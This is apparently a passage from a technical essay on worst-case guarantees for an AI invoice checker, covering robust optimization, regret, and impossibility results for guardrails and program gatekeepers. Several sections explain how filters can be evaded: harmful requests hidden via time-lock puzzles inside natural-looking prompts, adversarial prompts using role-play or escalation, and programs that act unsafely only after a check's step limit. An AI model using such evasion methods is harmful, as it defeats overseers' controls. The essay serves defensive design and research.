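The sets so far count how many cases change and take no account of how far each one moves. When an attacker starts from a real input and pays for every alteration, a designer can measure the cost of the changes. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* compares P and Q to two piles of sand. If moving one unit of sand from x to x′ costs c(x, x′), the distance between the piles is the lowest total cost of reshaping one into the other. The shift set contains every Q within a budget r:

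U = { Q : min over transport plans of E[c(x, x′)] ≤ r }

When c is a distance, this is a Wasserstein ball (other versions raise the distance to a power). Suppose it takes five minutes to turn a type A invoice into type E, no other alteration is possible, and attackers have an average of 0.1 minutes per invoice. They can convert 0.1/5 = 2% of all invoices. If the checker misjudges every type E invoice, the error rate is

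0.333% + 2% × (100% − 0.1%) = 2.3%

A new type no longer has zero probability, but the result is only as reliable as the estimate of how long each conversion takes. If a language model cuts that time from five minutes to five seconds, the same budget is enough to convert every type A invoice.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) describes two extremes for the radius of a Wasserstein ball. At radius zero, the ball contains only the distribution of the observed data. Once the radius reaches the greatest distance between any two possible inputs, the ball contains every distribution that puts all its weight on a single input.

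A Wasserstein budget is an average, so an attacker can spend it all on a few large changes. A perturbation set limits the change to each input instead. If N(x) contains everything within a small distance of x, such as images whose pixels differ too little for a person to notice, the worst-case risk is

W = E_P[ max over z in N(x) of ℓ(θ, z, y) ]

This fits an attacker who has to keep an input close to the original. For instance, with a limit of one minute per invoice, no type A invoice could become type E. Such a limit is a poor fit for a fraudster who writes an invoice from scratch, because there is no original to stay close to.

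In that formula the attacker chooses a separate change for each input. Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, consider one who has to choose a single transformation T before seeing any input and apply it to all of them:

W = max over T of E_P[ ℓ(θ, T(x), y) ]

Some adversaries must choose a single attack and use it on every input. Examples include a printed patch that confuses an image classifier and an attack prompt for a language model. The maximum over attacks is then taken outside the average over inputs, which can't raise the risk and may lower it compared with choosing an attack for each input. Suppose one trick makes an invoice checker misjudge 3% of invoices, a second makes it misjudge a different 2%, and the checker gets the rest right under both. An attacker who must commit to one trick can cause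 an error rate of at most 3%, while one who can choose a trick for each invoice can cause 5%.

Montasser and colleagues assume that a transformation leaves the correct answer unchanged. This is true of rotating a scanned invoice, but may not be true of replacing the bank account number on it. They also point out that a rich enough family of transformations can turn almost any distribution of numerical inputs into any other, so describing shifts as transformations constrains the attacker only if the set of allowed transformations is limited.

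### Known groups and named variables

If the firm has already divided its inputs into groups and the attacker can only choose among them, the shift set contains every mixture of the groups. The worst mixture consists entirely of the worst group, so

W = max over groups g of R(θ, P_g)

where P_g is the distribution within group g. For the invoice types this is 40%. The difference from the average can be large in real data too. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026), XGBoost, a popular method for data in tables, had a mean score of 72.9 over five benchmarks but only 46.0 on the worst subgroups. The guarantee says nothing about an attacker who finds a weak spot inside a group, since it treats the cases within each group as a fixed distribution.

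Causal manipulations fit an attacker who controls only certain variables, Z. As with the patients' ages in the rural hospital, only the distribution of Z changes:

U = { Q = ν(Z) × P(everything else | Z) : ν is any distribution of Z }

For the invoices, Z is the type, and the worst-case risk is again 40%. A causal model is most useful when there are many variables, because it determines which relationships still hold after the manipulation. For some sets of this kind, the best predictor uses only the direct causes of the outcome. But someone has to supply the model, and *Causality and Generalizability* (Jakobsen, 2021) stresses that observational data cannot establish causal relationships without assumptions that the data cannot refute. The firm could study its archive for years without learning whether suppliers can forge better type D invoices.

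### Combining two sets

A divergence set limits the size of a shift but includes changes that nobody could bring about. A causal set includes only changes to named variables but lets them be arbitrarily large. Singh and colleagues take the intersection, in a method they call RISe:

U = { Q = ν(Z) × P(everything else | Z) : D(ν, P(Z)) ≤ δ }

In their experiments, D limits the density ratio and excludes shifts that give positive probability to inputs that had none in the past. The tenfold bound on invoice types defines a set of this kind. The worst-case error under this bound is 1.63%, compared with 3.33% when individual mistakes can become ten times as common and 40% when the mix of types can change without limit.

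RISe assumes that the causal graph has no cycles and that no unmeasured variable influences several of the measured ones. It also assumes that nothing else in the model causes the variables that shift. This last assumption makes the calculation tractable, because the designer can replace P(Z) with ν(Z) and leave every other factor unchanged. The assumption would fail for the invoices if, for example, the size of an order affected which type of invoice a supplier sent.

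One test used a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The simulated patient is in one of 1,440 states, defined by four vital signs and whether the patient is diabetic. At each step a policy chooses among three treatments and their combinations. Discharge from intensive care earns +1 and death −1. Singh and colleagues asked how badly a policy learned from data with 20% diabetics could do if the share of diabetics and the fluctuations in their glucose levels changed.

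| Assumed shift | Estimated value of the policy |
|---|---|
| None | −0.037 |
| Any change in how the patient's state develops, within the bound | −0.939 |
| Changes in glucose levels only, within the same bound (RISe) | −0.662 |

The bound allowed each transition to become at most 1.25 times as likely. Because it applies at every step, a 20-step sequence of events can become up to 1.25^20, or about 87 times, as likely. With the broad set, the policy looks almost as bad as certain death. RISe gives a less extreme estimate because it does not let the adversary change blood pressure or heart rate directly.

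However, a smaller set always gives a less pessimistic estimate, and this experiment did not compare the estimates with the policy's actual performance after a shift. A second experiment did, using records of 5,528 patients who took warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The researchers estimated how accurately a policy would choose doses as the racial mix of the patients changed. The estimates had a mean squared error of about 0.7 with the broad set and about 0.1 with no allowance for a shift, and RISe had a lower error than either. So using a set that was much too broad was worse than ignoring the shift. But in a test on synthetic data, the broad set gave the best estimates when the shifts were large, which suggests that RISe's advantage depends on getting the size of the shift roughly right.

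The idea of intersecting sets is not specific to causal models. *Contextual Optimization under Covariate Shift* (2024) intersects Wasserstein balls, for example.

### Sets that are too small or too large

The invoice checker has now had many different worst-case error rates, although nothing about the checker has changed.

| Shift set | Worst-case error | Can include type E |
|---|---|---|
| Past mix only | 0.333% | No |
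| 1% of invoices chosen freely from known types | 0.73% | No |
| 1% of invoices with any content | 1.33% | Yes |
| No type more than 10 times as common | 1.63% | No |
| KL divergence of at most 0.12 | 2.0% | No |
| 2% of invoices converted from type A to type E | 2.3% | Yes |
| Any mix of known types | 40% | No |
| Any input at all | 100% | Yes |

A set with a higher figure may miss attacks that the sets above it cover. A firm that prepares for any mix of known types accepts a very pessimistic estimate but still has no guarantee about type E.

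Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, express the choice of size as a trade-off. They train a model against a Wasserstein ball of radius r and bound its excess loss in the environment where it is actually used:

excess loss ≤ L × (distance from the ball to the real environment) + penalty(r) + terms that do not depend on r

L measures how sharply the loss can change with the input. Enlarging the ball shortens the distance in the first term until the ball contains the real environment and the distance is zero. The penalty keeps growing if the ball is enlarged further.

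A set that is too small is hard to notice in advance, because every test inside the set succeeds and the mathematics is correct, but the attacker can choose a shift outside it. The first sign may be a loss in live use that exceeds the supposed worst case. The firm can look for earlier signs by comparing incoming invoices with the set. If type D rises above 1% of invoices, the tenfold bound no longer holds. A single invoice of an unknown type shows that the list of types was incomplete, even if the checker judged that invoice correctly.

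Using a statistical rule to choose the set's size can make the set too small. In many theoretical results, the radius shrinks as the sample grows, because it is meant to account for the difference between a sample and the population it came from. Li and colleagues note that such sets protect against overfitting and are not designed for a substantial shift. A firm with ten million past invoices knows its past mix very precisely, but its suppliers can change what they send just as easily as if it had a thousand.

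Designers can tell that a set is too large when the worst-case risk no longer distinguishes good systems from bad ones. If the set includes every possible input, two checkers that can each be fooled by some invoice both have a worst-case error of 100%, even if one makes half as many mistakes on every known type. The best rule may also no longer depend on the data. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* describes an investment problem in which the best portfolio becomes an equal split among all available assets as the radius of a Wasserstein ball around past returns grows without limit.

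Less extreme sets can have drawbacks too. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) shows that training against a divergence set trades some average performance for better performance on the hardest cases, and warns that this may not help with shifts other than the worst one.

When losses have no upper limit, even a small contamination set gives an infinite worst-case risk. If 1% of invoices can have any content and any amount, the firm's possible loss is unlimited. Chen and colleagues deal with this by confining the contamination to a region that contains most of the past data and bounding the remaining losses separately. That is reasonable for accidental errors, but a fraudster has no reason to stay inside the region. The firm can instead cap the loss on each invoice. If the checker cannot pay more than $10,000 on any invoice without a clerk's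 approval, arbitrary content in 1% of invoices adds at most $100 to the average loss per invoice.

Sometimes a designer knows the likely direction of a shift but cannot put a number on its size. Li and colleagues compare a fixed set with robust satisficing, which replaces the boundary with a rate. The designer chooses an acceptable loss τ, and the method looks for a decision with the smallest k such that

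E_Q[loss] ≤ τ + k × distance(Q, P) for every Q

In one analysis, a fixed set is preferable when the designer knows the size of the shift but not its direction. Robust satisficing can do better when the designer knows the direction but has badly underestimated the size.

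## Choosing a guarantee that can be met

If suppliers can send anything, no fallible checker has a useful bound on its worst-case error. The firm can either rule out some environments or ask for a different kind of guarantee. Five kinds are common.

| Guarantee | Definition | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded worst-case risk | In every environment of the shift set, the expected loss is at most c | A limit on losses that the firm cannot afford to exceed |
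| Bounded worst-case regret | In every environment, the expected loss is at most c above that of the best available rule for that environment | Choosing between rules when some environments are much noisier than others |
| Correctness on all but a small fraction of inputs | When inputs come from a stated distribution, an error has a probability of at most α | Random variation that nobody chooses, such as dirt on a scanner |
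| Security against limited attackers | An attacker with less than a stated amount of computing power almost never succeeds, provided that a certain mathematical problem is hard | Digital signatures on purchase orders |
| A property of actions on every input | Whatever the input, the system's action belongs to a permitted set | Payments, deletions and other actions that simple software can check |

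A system that may abstain can often meet a stricter limit on errors, at the cost of leaving some inputs undecided.

### Risk and regret

Suppose the firm must commit to one rule before it knows how its suppliers will describe their goods. In a noisy environment, the descriptions are so vague that the best available rule misjudges 30% of invoices. In a clean environment, suppliers give exact part numbers, and the best rule misjudges 1%. The firm is choosing between rules X and Y.

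| | Noisy | Clean | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of X | 30% | 25% | 30% |
| Error of Y | 32% | 2% | 32% |
| Lowest possible error | 30% | 1% | |
| Regret of X | 0 points | 24 points | 24 points |
| Regret of Y | 2 points | 1 point | 2 points |

X has the lower worst-case risk. Both rules do worst in the noisy environment, where X is two points better, so Y's 23-point advantage in the clean environment doesn't affect worst-case risk. Y has the lower worst-case regret, because regret subtracts unavoidable error, which is most of the error in the noisy environment.

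An adversary who wants as many errors as possible will choose the noisy environment whichever rule the firm adopts, and against that adversary X really is better. Otherwise the answer depends on how often each environment occurs. If a share q of invoices comes from the noisy one, X makes fewer errors only when

30q + 25(1 − q) < 32q + 2(1 − q)

which requires q to be above 92%.

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, give a case that one can solve by hand. The outcome is 1 with probability μ and 0 otherwise, and μ can be anything from ½ to 1. A rule predicts a single number f and pays the squared error, so that

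risk = f² − 2μf + μ

regret = (f − μ)²

The outcome is noisiest at μ = ½ and certain to be 1 at μ = 1. Predicting f = ½ minimizes the worst-case risk, with a risk of ¼ in every environment, but its regret at μ = 1 is ¼. Predicting f = ¾ reduces the worst-case regret to 1/16 but raises the worst-case risk to 5/16.

Agarwal and Zhang do not claim that regret is always the better criterion, and they construct an example in which it does badly. With round numbers, three rules have these error rates in two environments:

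| Rule | First environment | Second environment | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 60 points |
| 2 | 50% | 90% | 50 points |
| 3 | 51% | 40% | 51 points |

Minimizing regret selects rule 2, which saves one point in the first environment and loses 50 in the second. This happens because rule 1, which is perfect in one environment and useless in the other, sets a standard that neither of the other rules can approach. Minimizing worst-case risk selects rule 3, which Agarwal and Zhang call arguably the right choice.

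A bound on regret also doesn't limit losses. X has zero regret in the noisy environment but still misjudges 30% of invoices there. If the firm would go bankrupt at an error rate of 20%, it needs a bound on risk. No rule can meet that bound, so the firm has to change the environment, for instance by rejecting invoices without part numbers.

A firm that chooses regret can learn a suitable rule from past data if the density ratio is bounded, meaning that no input can become more than B times as common as before. Agarwal and Zhang show that, if losses are also bounded, the worst-case regret of a rule fitted to n past cases exceeds the lowest achievable by at most a term of order B/√n. Raising B from 10 to 100 may therefore take up to 100 times as much data for the same precision. However much past data the firm has, the guarantee does not cover type E invoices, which have never occurred before.

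### All but a few inputs

Requiring a system to be right on every input in a set is often too strict. One alternative is to require it to be right on nearly all of them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) devotes a chapter to this idea, called probabilistic robustness, as a way to balance average-case and worst-case performance. For example, an image classifier would have to be right under most small changes to a picture instead of all of them.

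The weakness is that "most" refers to a distribution, and the attacker need not draw from it. If the system fails on a fraction α of inputs under the distribution P, and the attacker can make any input at most ρ times as common, then

failure rate under attack ≤ ρ × α

Suppose an invoice has 20 details of wording and layout that a supplier can each set in one of two ways, which gives 2^20, or about a million, versions. If the checker is right about 99.99% of them, α is 0.01%. A shift that makes any version at most ten times as common can raise the failure rate only to 0.1%, which is still low. But the checker is wrong about roughly 105 versions, and a supplier who always sends one of those has made it about a million times as common. The bound is uninformative once ρ reaches 10,000, because it then allows a failure rate of 100%.

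A supplier who guesses would need about 10,000 attempts on average to find one of the 105. If the supplier can see the checker's score and each detail adds to the score separately, they can find the most favourable setting of all 20 details in 21 submissions, by submitting one version and then changing each detail in turn. Real models are more complicated, but the successful searches by Nasr and colleagues also typically needed few queries.

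So this guarantee suits variation that nobody selects. It can also work against an attacker when the defender randomizes after the attacker moves. If the firm makes a secret random choice after receiving an invoice, and only one choice in 10,000 would let that invoice through, the supplier has no way to search for those choices.

### Attackers with limited computing power

Cryptographers accept that a successful attack exists and try to make it infeasible to find. Trying every 128-bit key at a billion billion keys a second would take about ten trillion years. The guarantee fails if there is a shortcut, so it depends on the assumption, usually unproven, that some mathematical problem is hard.

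Such assumptions have recently come to seem less safe. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's newer standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies still plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027. Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that such testing strengthens cryptography. That is plausible, since the main evidence for a hardness assumption is that capable people have tried to break it and failed.

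The invoice firm can still require signed purchase orders. It should use the newer standards and be able to replace the signature scheme quickly. But a signature would only show who issued an order, so a dishonest supplier with a genuine order can still bill for goods that never arrived.

### Guardrails against every prompt

Vassilev (2025) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no finite set of guardrails can block every adversarial prompt to a language model. His argument extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem, under which no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth.

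Vassilev assumes a policy that makes some prompts unacceptable. There are infinitely many of these, because anyone can lengthen an adversarial prompt by putting a harmless sentence in front of it. He models the guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof the program can verify. He proves that for any checker, there is a true statement about the unacceptable prompts that the checker won't accept, whatever proof comes with it.

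The proof concerns statements of the form "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is an unacceptable prompt.

1. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many unacceptable prompts.
2. Now take a program that searches through all unacceptable prompts and all proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which it finds a valid proof of the statement.
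3. That program consists of fixed instructions and the number n. Writing n takes only about log₂ n bits. If n is a million, that is 20 bits, so even with 10,000 bits of instructions the program is far shorter than n.
4. If the search ever succeeded, a short program would have output x, and the statement it had just proved would be false. So the search never succeeds, and the true statements from the first step have no proof.

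This reasoning uses no unproven hardness assumption, so no advance in cryptography or AI can overturn it. But Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy does not follow from the theorem alone. The unprovable truths are about how far a prompt can be compressed, which a guardrail does not need to determine. Suppose a policy forbids every prompt containing the word "bomb". Infinitely many prompts contain it, so the theorem applies, and there are forbidden prompts whose incompressibility no checker can prove. A filter that searches for the word still blocks all of them.

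A second theorem covers real systems, which limit prompt length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a limit of 100,000 tokens per prompt, there are about 10^470,000 possible prompts. Vassilev points out that nobody has the resources to test them all. But one simple rule can cover an enormous number of prompts, so the count also does not show that every set of rules must fail.

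Vassilev's conclusion has better support from the way real policies work. They forbid requests with a harmful meaning, and people can express a meaning in countless ways. He lists role-play, poetic language, gradual escalation over a conversation, and pictures drawn with text characters. The repeated failure of published defences against adaptive attackers also supports his conclusion. As an empirical claim about current filters that judge the meaning of language, "there is always another prompt" is very likely right.

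NIST announced the result in June 2026, after a journal had published it, and recommended that developers treat security as ongoing work. It said they should have red teams (people who attack the system on its owner's behalf) search constantly for new adversarial prompts, update the guardrails against whatever they find, and limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack cost more than attackers can spend. This is good advice despite the gap in Vassilev's proof, because it doesn't depend on the proof.

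The cost target is harder to meet than it looks because attackers can reuse what they find. Suppose it costs $2,000 to find a prompt that fools the invoice checker, and the firm notices the fraud after losing $1,500. An attacker who targets only this firm loses $500. If 50 firms use the same checker, the same $2,000 brings in up to $75,000. In NIST's announcement, Vassilev similarly warns that an exploit found in one company's system usually soon turns up in attacks on others with the same weakness.

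### Rulebooks for programs

AI agents also write and run programs, and a gatekeeper may have to decide from the code whether a program is safe. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, examines three requirements: a program must never perform a forbidden operation, its published output must not depend on a secret, and it must eventually answer every request. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones, and must back each verdict with evidence a machine can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle assumes the agent may write any program, with no fixed limit on time or memory.

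He proves that no pair of rulebooks can then sort every program correctly for any of the three requirements. For the forbidden operation, the gatekeeper can confirm every violation by running the program until it happens, but it cannot certify every safe program. For secrecy and answering, it can confirm neither every compliant program nor every violation.

The reason is Alan Turing's halting problem. A program could run a calculation and perform the forbidden operation if the calculation ever ends. Such a program is safe exactly when its calculation runs forever, and no procedure can confirm this for every calculation that never ends. For instance, a program could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and perform the forbidden operation if it finds one. The gatekeeper would have to prove Goldbach's conjecture to certify that program.

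Such exceptions can be short and ordinary. For any correct rulebook, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program of about the same length that the rulebook fails to certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. A correct rulebook can't issue that certificate, so the program never performs the operation.

With a time limit of T steps, the gatekeeper can settle every case by running the program for T steps. No checker that is always right can be much faster in the worst case, because an adversary can write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. Pérez-Acle tried this on eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. Only the checker that ran the program for all T steps was always right about the program written against it.

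These theorems need no unproven hardness assumption either, and unlike Vassilev's they concern the judgement that the gatekeeper has to make. They are also strictly about adversaries. Among 2.2 million random programs, 1.6% were unsafe. An eight-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, the longest in the sample, while a 128-step test missed none at any length. An attacker can still defeat the 128-step test, which seems sufficient on average, by writing a program that does nothing unsafe until step 129.

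A gatekeeper can still give a useful guarantee if it does not have to judge every program. It needs a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse, but the list may leave out other safe programs. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating system's kernel, works this way, rejecting any program it cannot prove safe. This approach can exclude many safe programs. In Pérez-Acle's experiments with miniature programs, the simplest such list admitted 71.9% of the safe ones with three states and only 47.3% of those with five. The invoice firm may lose little by using such a list, since an agent that reconciles accounts could probably manage with a few approved templates.

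### Filters weaker than the model

A filter usually has much less computing power than the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker could exploit this difference. The paper assumes that the filter runs significantly faster than the model and must let ordinary prompts through. It also assumes that the defender can query the model while training the filter but can't use the model's internals afterwards. Given any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, the paper constructs a model and a source of adversarial prompts that no such filter can distinguish from the innocent ones.

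The attacker encrypts a harmful request and makes the key the solution to a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to set but slow to solve. Together, the puzzle and the encrypted request look like random bits. The attacker uses these bits in place of the random choices a text generator makes as it writes, so the resulting prompt reads like any other. The constructed model recovers the bits from the text, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. The filter doesn't have enough time to solve the puzzle.

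The puzzle is to compute

r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two secret primes and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. As far as anybody has shown publicly, someone who doesn't know the primes has to square r and take the remainder t times in a row, and extra computers don't help. The attacker chose the primes and can take a shortcut. In a toy case, n = 5 × 11 = 55, r = 2 and t = 10. Ten squarings give 16. Knowing the primes, one can instead reduce the exponent to 2^10 mod (4 × 10) = 24, and 2^24 mod 55 is also 16. With t at a billion and an n of 2,048 bits, the shortcut replaces a billion squarings with a few thousand multiplications.

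Ball and colleagues admit that the model is contrived. They prove that some models defeat every fast filter, which does not imply that any model now in use does. To defend the result's relevance, they cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from an Ethereum smart contract, which exploited a flaw that had once looked like a theoretical curiosity. The result matters most to a firm that uses a model it has no reason to trust, because the firm cannot make such a model safe by filtering prompts alone.

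Several extensions cover stronger filters. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, even a polynomial-time filter with more computing power than the model fails. The construction for output filters includes a standard of harm that neither the filter nor the model can consult, and a model whose harmful outputs look exactly like safe ones. Filters that rewrite prompts also fail if there are watermarks that survive the rewriting.

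Whether the hardness assumption still holds depends on the version of the result. Like RSA encryption, the puzzle above needs n to be hard to factor, and a large quantum computer would break it. Anthropic and OpenAI did not say in their joint statement whether RSA is among the systems with new weaknesses, so this version is now somewhat doubtful. Other researchers have built time-lock puzzles from a version of a lattice problem called learning with errors. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes a new but far from practical quantum attack on some lattice problems with extra algebraic structure. Anthropic reported no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and the group found that Anthropic's other results strengthen the case for lattices without that structure, so the general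 theorem still looks sound. The shared-key version is safer still because it needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and for a single hidden prompt it needs no unproven assumption.

A fast way to factor n would break this cryptography and let the filter solve the puzzle in time and read the hidden request. It would also let fraudsters forge any purchase orders that the firm still signs with RSA.

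### What the theorems leave open

Vassilev's argument and the result on filters are about judging text, and Pérez-Acle's is about judging arbitrary programs. The invoice firm can avoid these tasks if it states its guarantee in terms of payments. Suppose a separate payment service compares each request with a limit of $10,000 per invoice, a monthly limit per supplier and a list of approved accounts. These comparisons take a few steps whatever the invoice contains. A hidden instruction may well make the model request a forbidden payment, but the service will refuse it.

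All three works are consistent with this. Comparing two numbers requires no proof about prompts. Pérez-Acle considers it workable for software to intercept a forbidden operation as it happens, because the software does not have to predict what a program will do. Ball and colleagues note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, and an excessive payment is easy to recognise.

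The guarantee covers only what the firm has written down. With the $10,000 limit alone, a supplier who sends 90 invoices a month could collect $900,000. A monthly limit of $5,000 per supplier prevents that, but a fraudster who registers ten suppliers could still collect $50,000 a month. The guarantee also requires the payment service to be correct and out of the attacker's reach.

Some systems have no such property. If a chatbot can explain how to make a weapon, the text itself is harmful, and no simple comparison separates dangerous explanations from ordinary chemistry. The developer has to judge what the text means, so the limits on filters apply fully. NIST's goal of making attacks require more resources is more realistic here than a promise to block every harmful prompt.

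### A decision procedure

A designer can narrow the choice by asking three questions.

1. **Can anyone undo the harm?** If not, ask for a property of actions that holds on every input. If nobody can state one that simple software can check, have a person approve each action or do not automate it.
2. **How many attempts does an attacker get before the defender reacts?** If the attacker can try many times or copy a success, correctness on all but a few inputs is worth little. Bound the worst-case risk over a shift set that includes repeated attacks, or limit the attempts. If nobody is choosing the inputs, a small failure rate is enough.
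3. **What does a refusal cost?** If refusals are cheap, use a wide shift set and refuse whatever is doubtful. If they are expensive, compare the remaining rules by regret as well, so that preparing for the noisiest environment does not ruin performance in the others.

Suppose the invoice firm can't recover payments, a clerk's review costs $5 and catches every fraud, and a dishonest supplier sends 90 type D invoices for $1,000 each in a month when the firm receives 10,000 invoices. The checker would pay about 36 of the 90, and the firm would lose about $36,000. Sending every type D invoice to a clerk would take about 100 reviews and cost about $500. Sending all 10,000 invoices would cost $50,000, more than the firm would lose to the fraud. Holding every invoice of an unknown type would have cost nothing so far, because no supplier has ever sent one.

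## How designing an intervention differs from learning an invariant representation

A payment limit caps how much a fooled checker can cost the firm, but the firm also wants a checker that is harder to fool. One approach is invariant learning, which bases decisions only on relationships that were the same in every environment the firm has seen. Under some conditions this gives a worst-case guarantee, but an adversary who responds to the checker can easily break those conditions.

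### Finding what stays the same

Suppose the firm wants to estimate the value Y of the goods in a delivery. It knows the value it ordered, X₁, and the amount the supplier billed, X₂, both measured as differences from the average. Arjovsky and colleagues use an example with this structure, though not about invoices:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

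The order affects what arrives, and what arrives affects the bill. If σ² is 10 in one office and 20 in another, regressions give these results:

| Inputs used | Weights when σ² = 10 | Weights when σ² = 20 | Mean squared error when σ² = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Bill | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.95 |
| Order and bill | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.91 |

The rule that estimates the delivery from the order alone is the only one with the same weight in both offices. It is also by far the least accurate, so a developer who looked only at past accuracy would rely on the bill. But the supplier decides what to bill. If it bills 100 above the average regardless of what it delivers, the first office's combined rule estimates the delivery at about 91 above the average, and its mean squared error rises from 0.91 to about 8,300. The mean squared error of the rule that uses only the order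 stays at 10.

Invariant causal prediction, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced in 2016, searches for stable relationships by trying subsets of the inputs. For each subset, it fits a regression and checks whether the errors have the same distribution in every environment. Under suitable assumptions, this identifies direct causes of the outcome. However, 20 inputs already have about a million subsets to test, and the method makes little sense for images, where no single pixel causes the outcome. The method would also reject the order in the example above, because the errors are larger in the second office.

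Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM), which learns a representation φ of the inputs and a rule w that turns it into a prediction. Writing P_e for the distribution in training environment e, the method solves

minimize Σ_e R(w∘φ, P_e), provided that w is the best rule on top of φ in every e

For squared error, the condition means that the average outcome for a given value of φ(X) is the same in every training environment. Checking it directly is hard, so the practical version uses a penalty:

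minimize Σ_e { R(φ, P_e) + λ × s_e² }

Here φ(X) is the prediction, and s_e is the rate at which the loss in environment e changes when every prediction is scaled up slightly. If s_e is not zero, a different scale would give a lower loss in that environment, so the rule is not the best one there. λ determines how much a nonzero s_e counts relative to accuracy.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the practical version on coloured pictures of digits. The task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9, but they flipped a quarter of the labels, so no classifier could do better than 75% from shape alone. The colour agreed with the label in 80% of pictures in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment, while IRM reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test.

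*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) points out that the experimenters chose IRM's settings partly by its accuracy in the test environment. A firm cannot tune its checker this way, because nobody has yet made the attack it would need to test on.

### Why direct causes give the best worst case

Suppose an adversary can manipulate the inputs at will but cannot change the process by which the direct causes produce the outcome. Let C be the direct causes and m(C) the average outcome given C. Then no rule has a lower worst-case squared loss than predicting m(C).

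1. The adversary can leave C as it is and set all the other inputs at random, so that they carry no information about the outcome.
2. In this new environment, f cannot beat m(C), which is the best prediction from the information that remains.
3. The loss of m(C) is the same as before, because it ignores the inputs that changed.

So for any environment, there is another in which the loss of f is at least as high as the loss of m(C) in the first, and the worst-case risk of f is therefore at least that of m(C). Arjovsky and colleagues also let the noise in the outcome vary within a finite range, which does not affect the argument. In the delivery example, if σ² can be at most 20, the worst-case risk of using only the order is 20.

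The result depends on how freely the adversary can manipulate the other inputs. Suppose that σ² is 10 and that suppliers can overbill by at most b, perhaps because a clerk notices anything larger. The combined rule then has a worst-case error of about

0.91 + (0.91 × b)²

This is below 10 as long as b is less than about 3.3. So a firm that can limit overbilling this tightly should keep using the bill, even though the bill's relationship to the delivery is not invariant.

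### Patterns that only look invariant

The argument assumes that the direct causes are already known. Learning them from data is harder because a relationship can be the same in all the training environments by coincidence.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study a model with two kinds of features. Invariant features have the same relationship to the outcome in every environment, while environmental features have a different one in each. The learner sees a mixture of both. When the mixture is linear, invariant risk minimization (IRM) is certain to find the right predictor only if there are more training environments than environmental features. Otherwise, its best solution uses environmental features because they reduce the training error.

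For example, suppose two environmental features tend to be positive for honest invoices and negative for fraudulent ones, with equal amounts of noise. Their average sizes are 3 and 1 in one office, and 1 and 3 in another. Neither feature has a stable relationship to fraud, but their sum has an average size of 4 in both offices, so IRM accepts it. A third office where both averages are 1 would reveal the mistake. Ten offices are enough for nine environmental features, but a scanned invoice probably has many more.

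Nonlinear models can fail more badly. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the environmental features on inputs close to the training data and relies on them everywhere else. It agrees with the ideal invariant predictor on all but a tiny fraction of the training data, and IRM's penalty is almost the same for both. But in a sufficiently different environment it behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor. If the environmental features were reasonably predictive in every training environment and their correlations then reverse strongly enough, it is wrong more than about 97% of the time. The construction proves that such a predictor exists and scores well, but not that training usually finds it. Still, an adversary would look for inputs unlike the training data, and the training score gives almost no information about performance on those inputs.

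More environments do not always help the practical version of IRM. Kamath and colleagues simplify the coloured digits to two signals, X₁ and X₂, each equal to 1 or −1 like the outcome. X₁ disagrees with the outcome 10% of the time everywhere, and X₂ disagrees at a rate β that depends on the environment. By symmetry, one can describe a predictor by two numbers. Its prediction has the sign of X₁ and size a when the signals agree, and size b when they disagree (a negative b reverses the sign). Scaling the predictions does not help if

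(0.9 − 0.8β)a² + (0.1 + 0.8β)b² = (0.9 − β)a + (β − 0.1)b

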